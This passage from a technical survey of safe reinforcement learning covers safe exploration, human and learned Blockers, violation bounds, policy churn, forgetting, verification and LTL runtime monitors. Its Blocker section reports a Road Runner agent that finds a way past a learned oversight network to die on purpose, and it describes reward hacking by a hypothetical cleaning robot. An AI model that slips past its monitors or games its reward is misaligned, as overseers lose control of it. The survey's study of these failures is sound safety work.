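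They require that an agent recalled at an unpredictable moment be able to return to its starting state with at least a chosen probability, the safety level. The agent has to plan this return using only what it knows. Suppose two maps are equally likely, and the way home is to the left on one and to the right on the other. A way home exists on either map, but an agent that cannot tell the maps apart may take the wrong turn.

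Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. Their proof uses 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether an assignment of true and false can satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition offers three ways to satisfy it. They build an environment in which the way home passes through one stage for each condition, and a stage is open only if its condition is true. The agent has some chance of getting home exactly when an assignment satisfies the whole list. An efficient test for safe policies would therefore also solve 3SAT efficiently, which no known algorithm can do in general.

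Their practical method therefore uses a stricter requirement that a computer can check efficiently. It first finds the best policy for returning, then the best policy for exploring that keeps the probability of returning high enough. Every policy it accepts meets the original requirement, but it rejects some policies that also meet it. In one small example, it overestimated the probability of failure by a factor of two.

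In a simulation of a larger area of Mars, 2 kilometres by 1, caution helped the rover to learn more. An unrestricted explorer soon drove into a crater and got stuck. Measured by how much uncertainty about the terrain the rover removed in 15,000 steps, the results were:

| Required probability of return | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

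The required probability of safety could not be set to 100%, because the statistical model of the terrain gives every unseen slope some chance of being too steep. Even at 98%, an operator with fifty rovers would expect to lose about one. That failure rate may be acceptable for a rover, but it is far too high for a vehicle among pedestrians.

Being able to return also doesn't guarantee that a system keeps its invariants. For example, a car can usually still drive home after hitting a pedestrian. Moldovan and Abbeel mention that their method can also limit the probability of leaving a predefined safe set, but this requires knowing beforehand the safe set that exploration was supposed to discover.

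### A human who blocks actions

People can often recognize a dangerous action even if they could not have listed it in advance. Saunders and colleagues use this ability in human intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL), where a human reviews each action the agent proposes. If the action would be catastrophic, the human replaces it with a safe one and the agent receives a penalty, so the agent can learn that the action is bad without carrying it out.

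Nobody can watch an agent for a hundred million steps, so the scheme records the human's decisions and uses them to train a neural network, the Blocker. Once the Blocker does well on examples it has not seen, the human stops watching and the Blocker oversees the agent permanently.

Saunders and colleagues tested the scheme on three Atari video games, slowed down so that a human could keep up. They treated one outcome in each game as a catastrophe: moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level of Road Runner. The overseer could prevent each of these at the last moment, which made the task easier than preventing a catastrophe that becomes inevitable hundreds of frames before it happens.

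After 4.5 hours of human oversight, the Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped an agent trained to seek the catastrophe.

The Blocker failed in Road Runner, where dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of the first level, on which the agent could score more than on the second. The Blocker stopped the usual ways of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another: waiting for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen. The Blocker had apparently not seen enough similar examples to recognise the danger. Spending 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training data reduced the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. This is one-fiftieth of the rate without oversight, but still about 100 deaths per million frames.

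The agent could get past the Blocker without understanding it, because it tried many actions and learning reinforced those that led to more reward, including any that the Blocker wrongly let through. An error rate measured on ordinary play therefore underestimates the rate that an agent can later cause by exploring. For this reason, Mallozzi and colleagues prefer hand-written invariants, which cover fewer kinds of danger than a trained network but always block the violations they describe.

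Human time is the other limitation. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a human needs per observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the catastrophe, $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. Had they started with an agent that was already so careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which dangerous ledges are spread over many rooms, they estimate at least a year.

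The human can save time by watching only when the agent is somewhere unfamiliar. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* recommends giving the agent a designated supervisor to consult. The agent must then recognise every situation in which it needs help, and Saunders and colleagues stress that it must not miss a single danger.

In robotics, existing systems generally rely on a human operator to watch the robot, decide when to step in and correct it, according to *UniIntervene++* (2026). *UniIntervene++* transfers these tasks to a second learning agent and keeps the human as a backstop. This saves labour, but the second agent is also still learning, so safety during training depends on the human noticing its mistakes.

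A human overseer also needs to know which actions are dangerous. This is easy in Pong, and most people can see that a car is about to hit someone. But if nobody knows whether a new valve setting will burst the pipe, the overseer must either guess or forbid the setting.

### How many violations a learner needs

If none of this knowledge is available, the designer may have to accept some violations, perhaps in a test plant where they do little harm. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, study how many violations must be accepted. They accept that a learner without a model cannot avoid unsafe events during training, but show that these events need not continue indefinitely.

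Their simplest case has $K$ machines, of which $M$ are unsafe. Unsafe machine $a$ causes damage with probability $\mu_a$ each time the learner uses it. The learner keeps trying machines and permanently discards each one the first time it causes damage. It never discards a safe machine, and each unsafe machine causes damage exactly once, so finding all the unsafe machines takes $M$ violations.

Finding them can take a long time, however. A machine that fails once in a thousand uses will, on average, last a thousand uses before the learner discards it. If the learner picks at random among the remaining machines and every unsafe machine fails with probability at least $\mu_{\text{low}}$, the expected time to find them all is at most

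$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\text{low}}}\Big(M + (K-M)\log(M+1)\Big)$$

With 100 machines, 10 of them unsafe, and a minimum failure rate of 1%, this comes to about 22,600 uses. The learner cannot determine when it has finished unless it is given the minimum failure rate. For example, a machine that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 uses without a failure.

In most control problems, damage can also appear several steps after the mistake that made it inevitable. Castellano and colleagues handle this with a table of every state-action pair. The learner marks a pair as unsafe if it causes damage or leads to a state in which every action is already marked. The marks spread backwards from the damage, much as engineers compute the recoverable set from a model, but the learner uses real violations instead of a model.

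The expected number of steps needed to complete the table is finite and grows with the number of states and actions, the delay before damage appears, and the rarity of the least likely transition. The proof assumes that the learner can start in any state and try any unmarked action there. This is easy in a simulator, but nobody can start each trial with a real car already travelling at 20 metres per second in front of a wall.

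Finding the safe actions takes less data than finding the best one, because one violation is enough to rule an action out, while comparing two good actions requires precise estimates of both. Castellano and colleagues illustrate the benefit of knowing the safe actions with a simulated robot that steers around an obstacle. An agent given a completed table of safe and unsafe actions reached its goal in all 100 test runs, while an ordinary Q-learning agent succeeded in 49 after 50,000 episodes of training. The comparison leaves out the two million episodes used to fill the table, each of which ended after 100 steps or at the first collision.

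Some prior knowledge can greatly reduce the number of violations. In an example from *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021), the agent starts with a cautious estimate of what is safe and relaxes it only where its usual controller needs more freedom. It failed four times in 20 training episodes, the last in episode 15.

Other results limit how fast violations accumulate without showing that they stop. *Cautious Bayesian MPC* (2020), which studies a controller that learns the parameters of its model, proves that the proportion of unsafe episodes shrinks towards zero. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) adds up the amounts by which the agent exceeds its limit. With high probability, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the total after $T$ steps is at most of the order of

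$$S^2AH^2 + \sqrt{ST}$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the length of an episode. In a run a hundred times longer, the second term is ten times larger. The average per step falls towards zero, but the bound on the total keeps rising.

### Why exploration does not end

All these counts assume a fixed environment. Self-adaptive systems exist because environments change, and each change can make earlier discoveries wrong. In the heating plant, a setting that was harmless for years may burst a pipe that has since corroded. The plant has changed from environment A to environment B, and the agent cannot detect this from its records unless the corrosion affects some other measurement.

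A change in the environment affects actions that the agent already uses as well as untried ones. If a change makes three familiar actions unsafe, a learner that discards actions after their first violation needs three more violations to find them. One such change a month causes 36 violations a year for as long as the system runs. A repaired pipe may also make a discarded setting safe again, but the learner can discover this only by retrying the setting.

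The slow growth of the total also disappears. Suppose that the environment changes every $N$ steps and the agent starts learning afresh each time. After $T$ steps it has done so $T/N$ times, and the square-root terms add up to

$$\frac{T}{N}\sqrt{SN} = T\sqrt{\frac{S}{N}}$$

This grows in proportion to $T$, so the guaranteed average per step no longer falls towards zero. An agent that keeps some of its knowledge may do better, but only if it can tell which parts are still true.

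Developers also cause such changes. Each optional feature they add to a web application doubles the number of feature combinations, and nobody has observed the new ones under real traffic.

An agent that continues to learn can return to actions it had stopped taking, even in a fixed environment. Saunders and colleagues observed this in Pong. After mastering the game, their agent still attempted the catastrophic action about once in 80 episodes, although the Blocker prevented it each time. When the researchers switched off both further learning and random choice of actions, the attempts stopped, but when they switched off only the random choice, the attempts became more frequent.

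They attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old knowledge as it learns from new experience. An agent that avoids an action no longer receives the penalty for it, so its estimate of the action's value can drift. In the trained Pong agent, the probability of the catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. Agents that received the penalty but had no Blocker kept causing catastrophes, apparently because they had to repeat the mistake occasionally to remember it.

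## Why a learned policy is hard to predict

The Pong agent kept attempting a catastrophic action even after the researchers had switched off random choice, so the cause was its policy. Anyone with the network's weights and the current state can calculate the policy's action, or at least the probability of each action, but engineers need to know that the policy will not take a harmful action in *any* state the system might reach. If each of the 38 numbers in the bike-sharing agent's state could take only ten values, there would be 10<sup>38</sup> states, and checking a billion of them a second would take a computer about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> years. Mallozzi and colleagues also note that people can hardly tell from the weights which rules a network has learned.

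Engineers therefore have to infer what the policy does in most states from how training works, and training leaves gaps.

### Rare and unfamiliar states

Training raises the average return, so a state matters in proportion to how often the agent visits it. Suppose a policy makes a mistake that loses 1,000 points in one episode out of 100,000. Correcting the mistake would raise the average by 0.01 points per episode. Another change that gains 0.02 points per episode in routine situations would raise the average twice as much, even if it leaves the mistake in place.

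Rare states also seldom appear in the data. Many algorithms update the network from small random samples of past steps, called batches. With 32 steps in a batch, a state that accounts for one step in 100,000 appears in about one batch in 3,000, and the updates in between are computed without it.

Ordinary test runs can miss the resulting defects. In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) trained agents to collect apples on a five-by-five grid while avoiding poisoned ones, then trained them further on a grid with the apples in other places. Back on the first grid, every run was safe. But the researchers also checked each state in which a poisoned apple was one move away. In 7% of these states, on average, the agent's preferred action was to take the poisoned apple, but the runs had never reached the states where it did so.

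A state that is missing from the training data has no direct influence on the policy, yet the network still produces an action for it. Suppose a car's ice sensor read zero throughout training. Standard training changes the weights attached to an input only when the input is not zero, so these weights keep their random starting values and affect how hard the car brakes when the sensor first detects ice. Mallozzi and colleagues call failures in situations the system has never experienced the black swan problem. They add that misleading correlations in the data can have the same effect. For example, if every pedestrian in the training data used a marked crossing, the network may have learned to brake for crossings rather than people.

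Anisimov and colleagues also trained agents to cross a frozen lake, a grid of 16 squares, some of them holes in the ice. The agents reached the goal in every run, but after the researchers moved the holes, none of the ten agents ever reached it. One of the network's inputs indicated which layout was in use, but the agents had never trained on the second layout, so they had not learned what that input meant. Monitors that learn from past runs can fail on unfamiliar states for the same reason.

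### Rewards that describe the wrong goal

A policy can also do harm in familiar states because its designers described the goal badly. Mallozzi and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that may learn to switch off its camera if it is rewarded for not seeing any mess, or to make a mess first if it is rewarded for each act of cleaning. This is called reward hacking. The robot is hypothetical, but the Road Runner agent showed similar behavior when it learned to die so that it could replay an easy level.

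Designers can also leave a requirement out. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated two-legged robot, the half-cheetah, that earned reward for running fast but was supposed to stay below 3.2 metres per second. An ordinary learning algorithm, whose reward did not include the limit, accumulated about 15 times as much constraint violation as constrained policy optimisation, which accounted for it.

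Adding the missing requirement as a penalty can produce a different unwanted policy. In another of their tasks, a robot arm had to close a tap, push a button or close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug that stood in the way. When the researchers subtracted five times the mug's tilt from the reward, the average cost fell by about 80%, but the success rate fell from 88% to 14%. An arm can avoid tipping the mug by staying away from it, but this makes the tap, button or drawer harder to reach.

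### How an update changes other states

All of these problems affect even a policy that has stopped learning. In an adaptive system, the policy also keeps changing, and updates change its behavior in states they were not meant to affect.

If an agent keeps its Q-values in a table, each update changes one entry. In a neural network, all states share the same weights, so correcting one rating moves others. Let $f(x)$ be the network's rating of a state-action pair $x$, and let $g(x)$ be its gradient, which records how much the rating changes when each weight changes. After a small update aimed at $x$, the rating of another pair $\bar{x}$ changes by approximately

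$$\Delta f(\bar{x}) \approx \frac{g(\bar{x}) \cdot g(x)}{g(x) \cdot g(x)} \, \Delta f(x)$$

The fraction measures how far the two ratings depend on the same weights. In a table it is zero for any two different pairs.

Suppose the hot-water agent finds that opening the valve at 40 litres was better than expected and raises the rating for that action by 1 point. If the fraction for opening the valve at 95 litres is 0.3, the rating for opening it there rises by 0.3 points. If keeping the valve shut at 95 litres was rated only 0.2 points higher than opening it, and its rating has not changed, the agent will now open the valve at 95 litres, even though it has observed nothing new about a nearly full tank.

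This effect is called churn. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues first measured its size in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022). They studied DQN, a widely used method that combines Q-learning with a neural network, on Atari games. In a typical run, a single update changed the best-rated action in about 10% of states. At that rate, the best-rated action in an average state changes about a million times over the ten million updates of a full training run. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the best-rated action in 10% of states, the median guess was 1,000.

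The changes can continue after the agent has mastered its task. In Pong, the best-rated action still changed in about 5% of states per update after the score had stopped improving, and most of the changes were not swaps between equivalent actions. Schaul and colleagues continued the training with fixed data or fixed learning targets, and neither made much difference, which ruled out several explanations. Churn dropped sharply only when they trained just a linear function in place of the deep network. It was also lower when an algorithm kept the ratings of the best and second-best actions further apart, as the valve example suggests.

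Churn also makes the agent explore. In many games, DQN learned well with no random actions after the first 2% of training, because the policy changed so often that the agent tried many different actions anyway. Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero therefore doesn't stop a learning agent from trying new actions.

These figures are for methods that take the highest-rated action, where a tiny change in a rating can switch the action completely. Other methods adjust action probabilities directly, and some, such as proximal policy optimisation, discourage large changes, but only for the states in the current batch. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes churn in both the value and the policy networks, and shows how churn in each adds to churn in the other.

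*Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* (Tang, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) finds that churn gets worse as an agent works through a series of tasks. It traces this to gradients becoming more alike during training. The fraction in the formula above then moves away from zero for more pairs of states, so each update changes the policy in more states. The same change makes it harder for the network to learn anything new, a problem known as loss of plasticity.

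Tang and colleagues penalise changes in the network's output on a second batch that the update does not use. In a series of changing versions of CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, this churn penalty raised the average score from 62 to 160. A simpler method that holds the weights near their starting values scored 266 on the same series, although the churn penalty did best overall across four such series. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* instead proposes adding a fixed pathway with no learned weights to the network. Tang and colleagues' scores measure reward, not violations, and a method that reduces churn on average doesn't guarantee that the policy will still choose a particular safe action after the next update.

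### Forgetting what was safe

Churn is the effect of a single update. Over many updates, the changes can add up to catastrophic forgetting, which Saunders and colleagues blamed for the Pong agent's repeated attempts. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) treats forgetting as a general property of learning updates across networks and tasks. Nobody can yet predict how much an agent will forget. According to *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers have not quantified how forgetting depends on the similarity between the old and new tasks.

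Agents can forget safety constraints as well as skills. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025) reports that a method designed to prevent forgetting violated the safety constraints, while constrained policy optimisation, which is designed to respect constraints, suffered catastrophic forgetting.

In the 2026 robot-arm experiment, the arm practised each task for two million steps, then went through the whole sequence again. The rule about the mug never changed, but the agent trained with constrained policy optimisation caused a burst of violations when it first moved from the tap task to the button task. Unfamiliarity may explain that burst, but there was another when the button task came round again, after the agent had already spent two million steps on it. Coursey and colleagues conclude that the agent forgets the constraint when the reward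 changes.

The standard defence is elastic weight consolidation (EWC). After each task, the algorithm estimates how important each weight $\theta_i$ was to the agent's behaviour, records this as $F_i$, and adds a penalty to later training:

$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i \,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2$$

where $\theta_i^{*}$ is the weight's value at the end of the old task and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Important weights become expensive to move. On the half-cheetah, which lost and regained a leg every million steps, Coursey and colleagues combined EWC with a penalty for exceeding the speed limit. This combination had the lowest cost of the eight methods they compared and the second-lowest forgetting. On the robot arm it avoided the bursts of violations, but this was the same agent that completed only 14% of its tasks, against 85% for constrained policy optimisation.

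EWC is a penalty, so a large enough reward can outweigh it. Coursey and colleagues also made the problem easier than it would be in practice by telling the agent when the task changed. They treated safety as a limit on average cost, and they describe constraints that the agent must never violate as an open problem.

Forgetting was worse in some systems than in others, so an engineer who sees little of it in one system cannot assume the same of another. On a four-legged robot, most of the methods showed very little forgetting, partly because they were still improving when the sequence ended.

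### Why testing does not settle the matter

If nobody can predict the policy from its training, the obvious alternative is to run it and see. Testing does provide evidence, and the amount is easy to calculate. Suppose each trial independently fails with probability $p$. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

If a policy fails each independent trial with a small probability $p$, its chance of succeeding in $n$ trials in a row is about $e^{-pn}$. This chance is below 5% when $pn$ exceeds $\ln 20 \approx 3$, so after $n$ trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. A thousand successful trials rule out a failure rate above about 0.3% at that confidence level, but not a rate of 0.2%.

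The same rule holds for hours of operation. To show that a system fails less than once in a million hours, engineers must run it for about three million hours without a failure. That is 342 years of continuous driving for one vehicle, or 125 days for a fleet of a thousand. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours.

The calculation assumes that test conditions match those of later use. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) points out that agents often train in simulators and then work in changing environments, and that testing cannot guarantee that every corner case is found. A simulator can produce three million hours quickly, but the result applies to the simulator and may not hold in the environment where the agent is used.

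It also assumes that the policy stays the same throughout, but an adaptive system changes its policy by design. Suppose the thousand vehicles share a policy that changes once a day. Each version then accumulates at most 24,000 hours before the count restarts, and even a perfect record shows only that the version fails less than once in 8,000 hours.

Evidence about an old policy is still useful if the new policy is nearly the same, but its value shrinks quickly over long runs. Anisimov and colleagues describe an earlier method, SPoRt, that limits how much more probable the new policy may make any action. Suppose the limit is a 10% increase and the old policy had a one-in-a-million chance of a violation per run. Each step can multiply the probability of a harmful sequence of actions by 1.1, so after 100 steps the upper bound on the chance of a violation is about 1.4%. By 145 steps the bound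 exceeds 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

### Proving what a network will do

Formal verification replaces samples with a proof about every state in some set. The statement to prove has the form

$$\forall x \in X : \; f_\theta(x) \in Y$$

where $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $X$ is a set of inputs and $Y$ is the set of acceptable outputs. For the hot-water tank, engineers might try to prove that the network chooses to shut the valve at every level between 95 and 100 litres whenever the three-second rule allows it. A proof covers all of these levels, including the infinitely many that no test would try.

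A learned policy is hard to predict because of the neurons in its network. Many networks use neurons that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so each neuron is either on or off. For any fixed combination of on and off, the network is a linear function, which a computer can check easily. But 300 neurons have up to 2<sup>300</sup> combinations, about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. Some algorithms skip most of them, but no known algorithm can always do so. Zolfagharian and colleagues describe the verification of learned policies as computationally demanding and NP-complete, which puts it in the same class as the 3SAT problem.

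A faster approach starts from the range of the input and calculates a range for each neuron, layer by layer, instead of examining the combinations. The true output always lies within the calculated range, but that range can be much too wide. For example, if two neurons both copy an input between 0 and 1, and the output subtracts one from the other, the output is always 0, but the calculation treats the neurons as independent and gives a range from −1 to 1. These errors grow with the depth of the network, so the method may fail to prove a property that is true.

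Whether current tools can verify a network depends mostly on how many of its neurons could be either on or off within the set $X$, so no single number of neurons marks their limit. The tools may easily verify a large network over a tiny range of inputs but fail on a much smaller one over all of its inputs. Tool developers compare their methods in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in the 2025 round, which had 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems.

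For policies that work from camera images, stating the property can be harder than proving it. The DQN agent in the churn experiments had 1.7 million weights and took 84-by-84-pixel images as input. Nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. Engineers can instead prove that small changes to a particular image will not change the action, but the proof does not cover images with a pedestrian in a different place.

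Proving that the network shuts the valve at 95 litres also doesn't prove that this is early enough to maintain the invariant. Engineers still need a model of the tank to calculate the recoverable set, and can then try to prove that the network's actions always keep the tank within it.

### Freezing the policy or checking each update

A proof applies to one set of weights, so the simplest response is to stop learning once verification has succeeded. The evidence then stays valid until the environment changes. This suits a system whose surroundings rarely change, but the policy can no longer adapt, and adaptation was the reason for using reinforcement learning. The agents on the frozen lake were perfectly safe on the old layout but never reached the goal on the new one.

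One compromise is to let a copy of the policy learn while the system acts on an older, approved version. The DQN experiments suggest that this need not slow learning much. Schaul and colleagues let the agent act on a copy of its network and varied how often they refreshed that copy. Refreshing it about once every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit for exploration, so a checker could examine one version in a thousand. Each check would have to be fast, because 1,000 updates correspond to 16,000 frames, which is less than five minutes of play at 60 frames per second.

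Checking each policy update statistically takes too long if the permitted failure rate is very low. Repeated checks take even longer because each one must be stricter to limit the total risk. If a check wrongly accepts a bad update 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of 20 bad updates gets through is 64%. To keep the total risk at 5% over 1,000 updates, each check may wrongly accept a bad update only 0.005% of the time. Showing a failure rate below one in a million hours would then require about ten million hours of failure-free operation for every update, instead of three million. Statistical checks are more practical when a modest failure rate is acceptable and a simulator can supply the runs, as in Mestres and colleagues' method.

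The alternative is a proof that remains valid after the update. Anisimov and colleagues do this by verifying a whole region of weights. They start with a policy that is already safe and a rule that labels an action unsafe if it could lead to an unsafe state at the next step. They use the rule to list every state in which at least one action is unsafe. They then look for the largest box around the current weights within which the network's preferred action is safe in every listed state. For this they use the range calculation described above, with the weights as the uncertain quantities.

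To test a box, they add up the probabilities that the policy gives to safe actions. Suppose a state has three safe actions and one unsafe one. If the unsafe action were the most probable, the safe actions could total at most 75%, because none could be more probable than the unsafe one. A total above 75% therefore proves that the most probable action is safe.

After this, learning continues with any gradient-based algorithm, and each update ends by moving stray weights back to the edge of the box. If the box allows a weight to lie between 0.30 and 0.50 and an update changes it to 0.56, the algorithm sets it to 0.50. No further proof is necessary. On the frozen lake, after the agents had adapted to a new layout, the results were:

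| Method of adapting | Safe runs, old layout | Goal reached, old layout | Goal reached, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| EWC | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 90% | 100% |

On larger lakes of up to 64 squares, SafeAdapt stayed completely safe on the old layout but did slightly worse on the new one.

The guarantee covers only the old layout. If the holes move, the old labels do not show where the new holes are, and the agent can still fall in while it learns. SafeAdapt therefore solves forgetting but not unsafe exploration. It also assumes that the agent always takes its preferred action, whereas an agent that is still learning usually tries others too.

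The method requires a finite list of states, so it does not directly cover a continuous water level or a car's speed. It also requires every listed state to have a safe action, and a car that is too close to a cliff to stop has none. Engineers would have to label any action that leaves the recoverable set as unsafe, which again requires a model of the brakes. The range calculation may also make the box so small that it contains no useful policy for the new task.

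Verifying a learned policy and monitoring it require much the same knowledge of the environment, but verification takes far more computation. It has to cover every state the system could reach and every policy it might learn, while a monitor only has to check one proposed action in the current state. The size of the network that proposed the action doesn't affect that check.

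## Predicting a violation from a model of the environment

Before a monitor can check a proposed action, engineers have to write the invariant in a form that a program can evaluate. A common choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Pnueli introduced in 1977. It treats a run as a sequence of steps and adds a few operators to ordinary logic:

- $\mathbf{X}\,p$ ("next") means that $p$ holds at the next step.
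- $\mathbf{G}\,p$ ("always") means that $p$ holds now and at every later step.
- $\mathbf{F}\,p$ ("eventually") means that $p$ holds now or at some later step.
- $p\,\mathbf{U}\,q$ ("until") means that $q$ holds at some step and $p$ holds at every step before it.

Alshiekh and colleagues write the rules for the hot-water tank this way, with one step per second. Two of the rules are

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{level} < 100) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbf{G}\big((\text{closed} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{open}) \rightarrow (\mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}\,\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}\,\text{open})\big)$$

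The formula on the right is meant to limit wear on the valve. If the valve is closed now and open one second from now, it must also be open two and three seconds from now. A matching formula covers closing, and another requires the level to stay above zero.

### What a monitor can conclude without a model

An LTL formula describes a run that never ends, but a monitor only has the part of the run that has already happened. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore define three verdicts. If $u$ is the run so far, $\varphi$ the formula and $\sigma$ any infinite continuation, the verdict is

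- **satisfied** if $u\sigma$ satisfies $\varphi$ for every $\sigma$,
- **violated** if $u\sigma$ breaks $\varphi$ for every $\sigma$,
- **inconclusive** otherwise.

One of their examples is the rule that a program must not start any parallel threads until it has finished initialising, written $\neg\text{spawn}\;\mathbf{U}\;\text{init}$. The verdict is inconclusive until one of these events happens. It then permanently becomes "satisfied" if initialisation finishes first, or "violated" if a thread starts first.

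To compute the verdict, their method builds two automata, one that accepts the runs satisfying the formula and one that accepts the runs breaking it. It discards every state from which no accepted run can follow, then feeds each new observation to both automata. The formula is violated if the automaton for satisfying runs has no state left, and satisfied if the other automaton has none left. In the worst case the monitor's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but this rarely matters in practice. Bauer and colleagues generated monitors for 97 formulas from a collection of real specifications. For 54 of them, the number of states was in the same range as the length of the formula. The other 43 can never produce a verdict, because no finite stretch of a run settles them. The same is true of $\mathbf{G}\mathbf{F}\,p$, which requires $p$ to hold infinitely often.

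Bauer and colleagues prove that their monitor reports a violation at the earliest step at which no continuation can satisfy the formula. For an invariant $\mathbf{G}\,p$, however, that is the step at which the violation happens, when $p$ first becomes false. Suppose the tank holds 99 litres and the valve has just opened. The level stays at 99 forever in one continuation and reaches 101 a second later in another, so the verdict is inconclusive. The verdict would be the same at 10 litres, because $\sigma$ ranges over every sequence of observations, including one in which the level jumps from 10 litres to 101 in a second. The monitor can also never report that $\mathbf{G}\,p$ is satisfied.

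Rules about the system's own actions are an exception. If the valve opened a second ago, closing it now would break the three-second rule, and a monitor can detect this from the rule and the proposed action alone. According to Mallozzi and colleagues, a monitor without a model can base its predictions only on the structure of the property, how far the run has already satisfied it, and how many actions away a failure is. None of this shows how fast the water will rise, so early warning of an overflow has to come from assumptions about the environment.

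### Ruling out impossible futures

The simplest way to add such assumptions is to keep the three verdicts but consider only the continuations that a model allows. For the car 30 metres from the cliff, the model includes the strength of the brakes. The car goes over the edge in every continuation the model allows, so the monitor can report the violation about two seconds before it happens.

*Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) describes a tool that works this way and was tested on a simulated rover inspecting a nuclear waste store. The rover drives to five waypoints and measures the radiation at each. It must return to the entrance and abort the mission if a reading is orange or red. The model, reused from the rover's design, lists which events can follow each other. For each new event, the tool first checks whether the model allows it, and rejects the run if not. Otherwise,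 it runs the model alongside the two automata for the formula and checks whether any allowed continuation could still satisfy the formula, and whether any could still violate it.

The warning time is the number of events between the tool's verdict and the later event that makes the outcome obvious:

| Run | Property | Verdict | Warning (events) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal mission | All five waypoints visited | Satisfied | 8 |
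| Normal mission | Mission completed | Satisfied | 0 |
| Red reading, rover aborts | Mission completed | Violated | 2 |
| Red reading, rover aborts | Dangerous reading leads to abort | Satisfied | 1 |
| Red reading, rover carries on | Mission completed | Run rejected | 0 |

A monitor without a model would give the eight-event warning at the same event, because no continuation can undo the visits once the rover has moved to its fifth waypoint. After a red reading, however, a monitor needs the model to rule out that the rover will still complete its mission.

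The only run in the table with a real safety fault is the one in which the rover ignores a red reading, and the tool gives no advance warning of it. The tool predicts what will happen if the rover follows its model, so it can detect a departure from the model only when the departure occurs. Ferrando and colleagues present the early verdicts as information for a human operator or for replanning, and leave enforcement to future work.

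Such a monitor gives more warning when more of the future is already fixed. In artificial runs where one event decided the outcome and a forced sequence of events followed, the tool gave its verdict 2 events early when the sequence had one event and 21 events early when it had 20.

### Inevitable and avoidable violations

Once every possible continuation breaks an invariant, the violation can no longer be prevented, but an early verdict can still limit the damage. For example, if a car can no longer avoid going over a cliff, the passengers may still have time to brace themselves.

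For the hot-water tank, the verdict stays inconclusive until the water passes the limit, even though the model of the tank is correct. While the valve is open, water can flow out as fast as it flows in, at 1 litre per second, so the level may stay the same. Suppose the tank holds 99 litres and the valve must remain open for another two seconds. The tank will overflow unless demand is high, but demand could be high, so a continuation without an overflow exists.

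The mistake is to count a lucky future as a reason not to worry. Demand is under the control of the people using the hot water, and the controller cannot choose it. Ehlers and Finkbeiner, in *Monitoring Realizability*, separate what the system chooses from what the environment chooses, and so divide the inconclusive verdict in two. Their four verdicts are:

- **Violation:** no continuation satisfies the specification.
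- **Unrealizable:** some continuation satisfies it, but the environment can force a violation.
- **Realizable:** the system can make sure that the specification holds, although a wrong choice could still break it.
- **Fulfilled:** every continuation satisfies it.

Ehlers and Finkbeiner use a car's ignition controller as an example. It must charge a coil before it produces a spark, may start charging only when it receives an ignition request, and must eventually answer every request with a spark. If a request arrives and the controller fails to charge the coil at the next step, it cannot produce the required spark unless another request arrives. A monitor with three verdicts stays inconclusive, because the driver might turn the key again. Their monitor immediately reports "unrealizable". In the example, the driver does try again, the controller charges the coil, and the verdict returns to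 "realizable".

For an invariant, the realizable states are the recoverable set. The tank at 99 litres with a valve that cannot yet close is unrealizable. The car at 30 metres is also unrealizable, even if a lucky escape is still possible, such as a patch of mud that slows it down. But a monitor that reports "unrealizable" after the valve has opened is too late to guarantee the invariant, because opening the valve was the harmful decision.

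Preventing a violation therefore requires checking the *next* state, the check that makes the car brake at 41 metres. An action with any possible outcome outside the recoverable set could remove the last sure way of avoiding a violation, even if the violation is several steps away and may never happen.

### Solving the game

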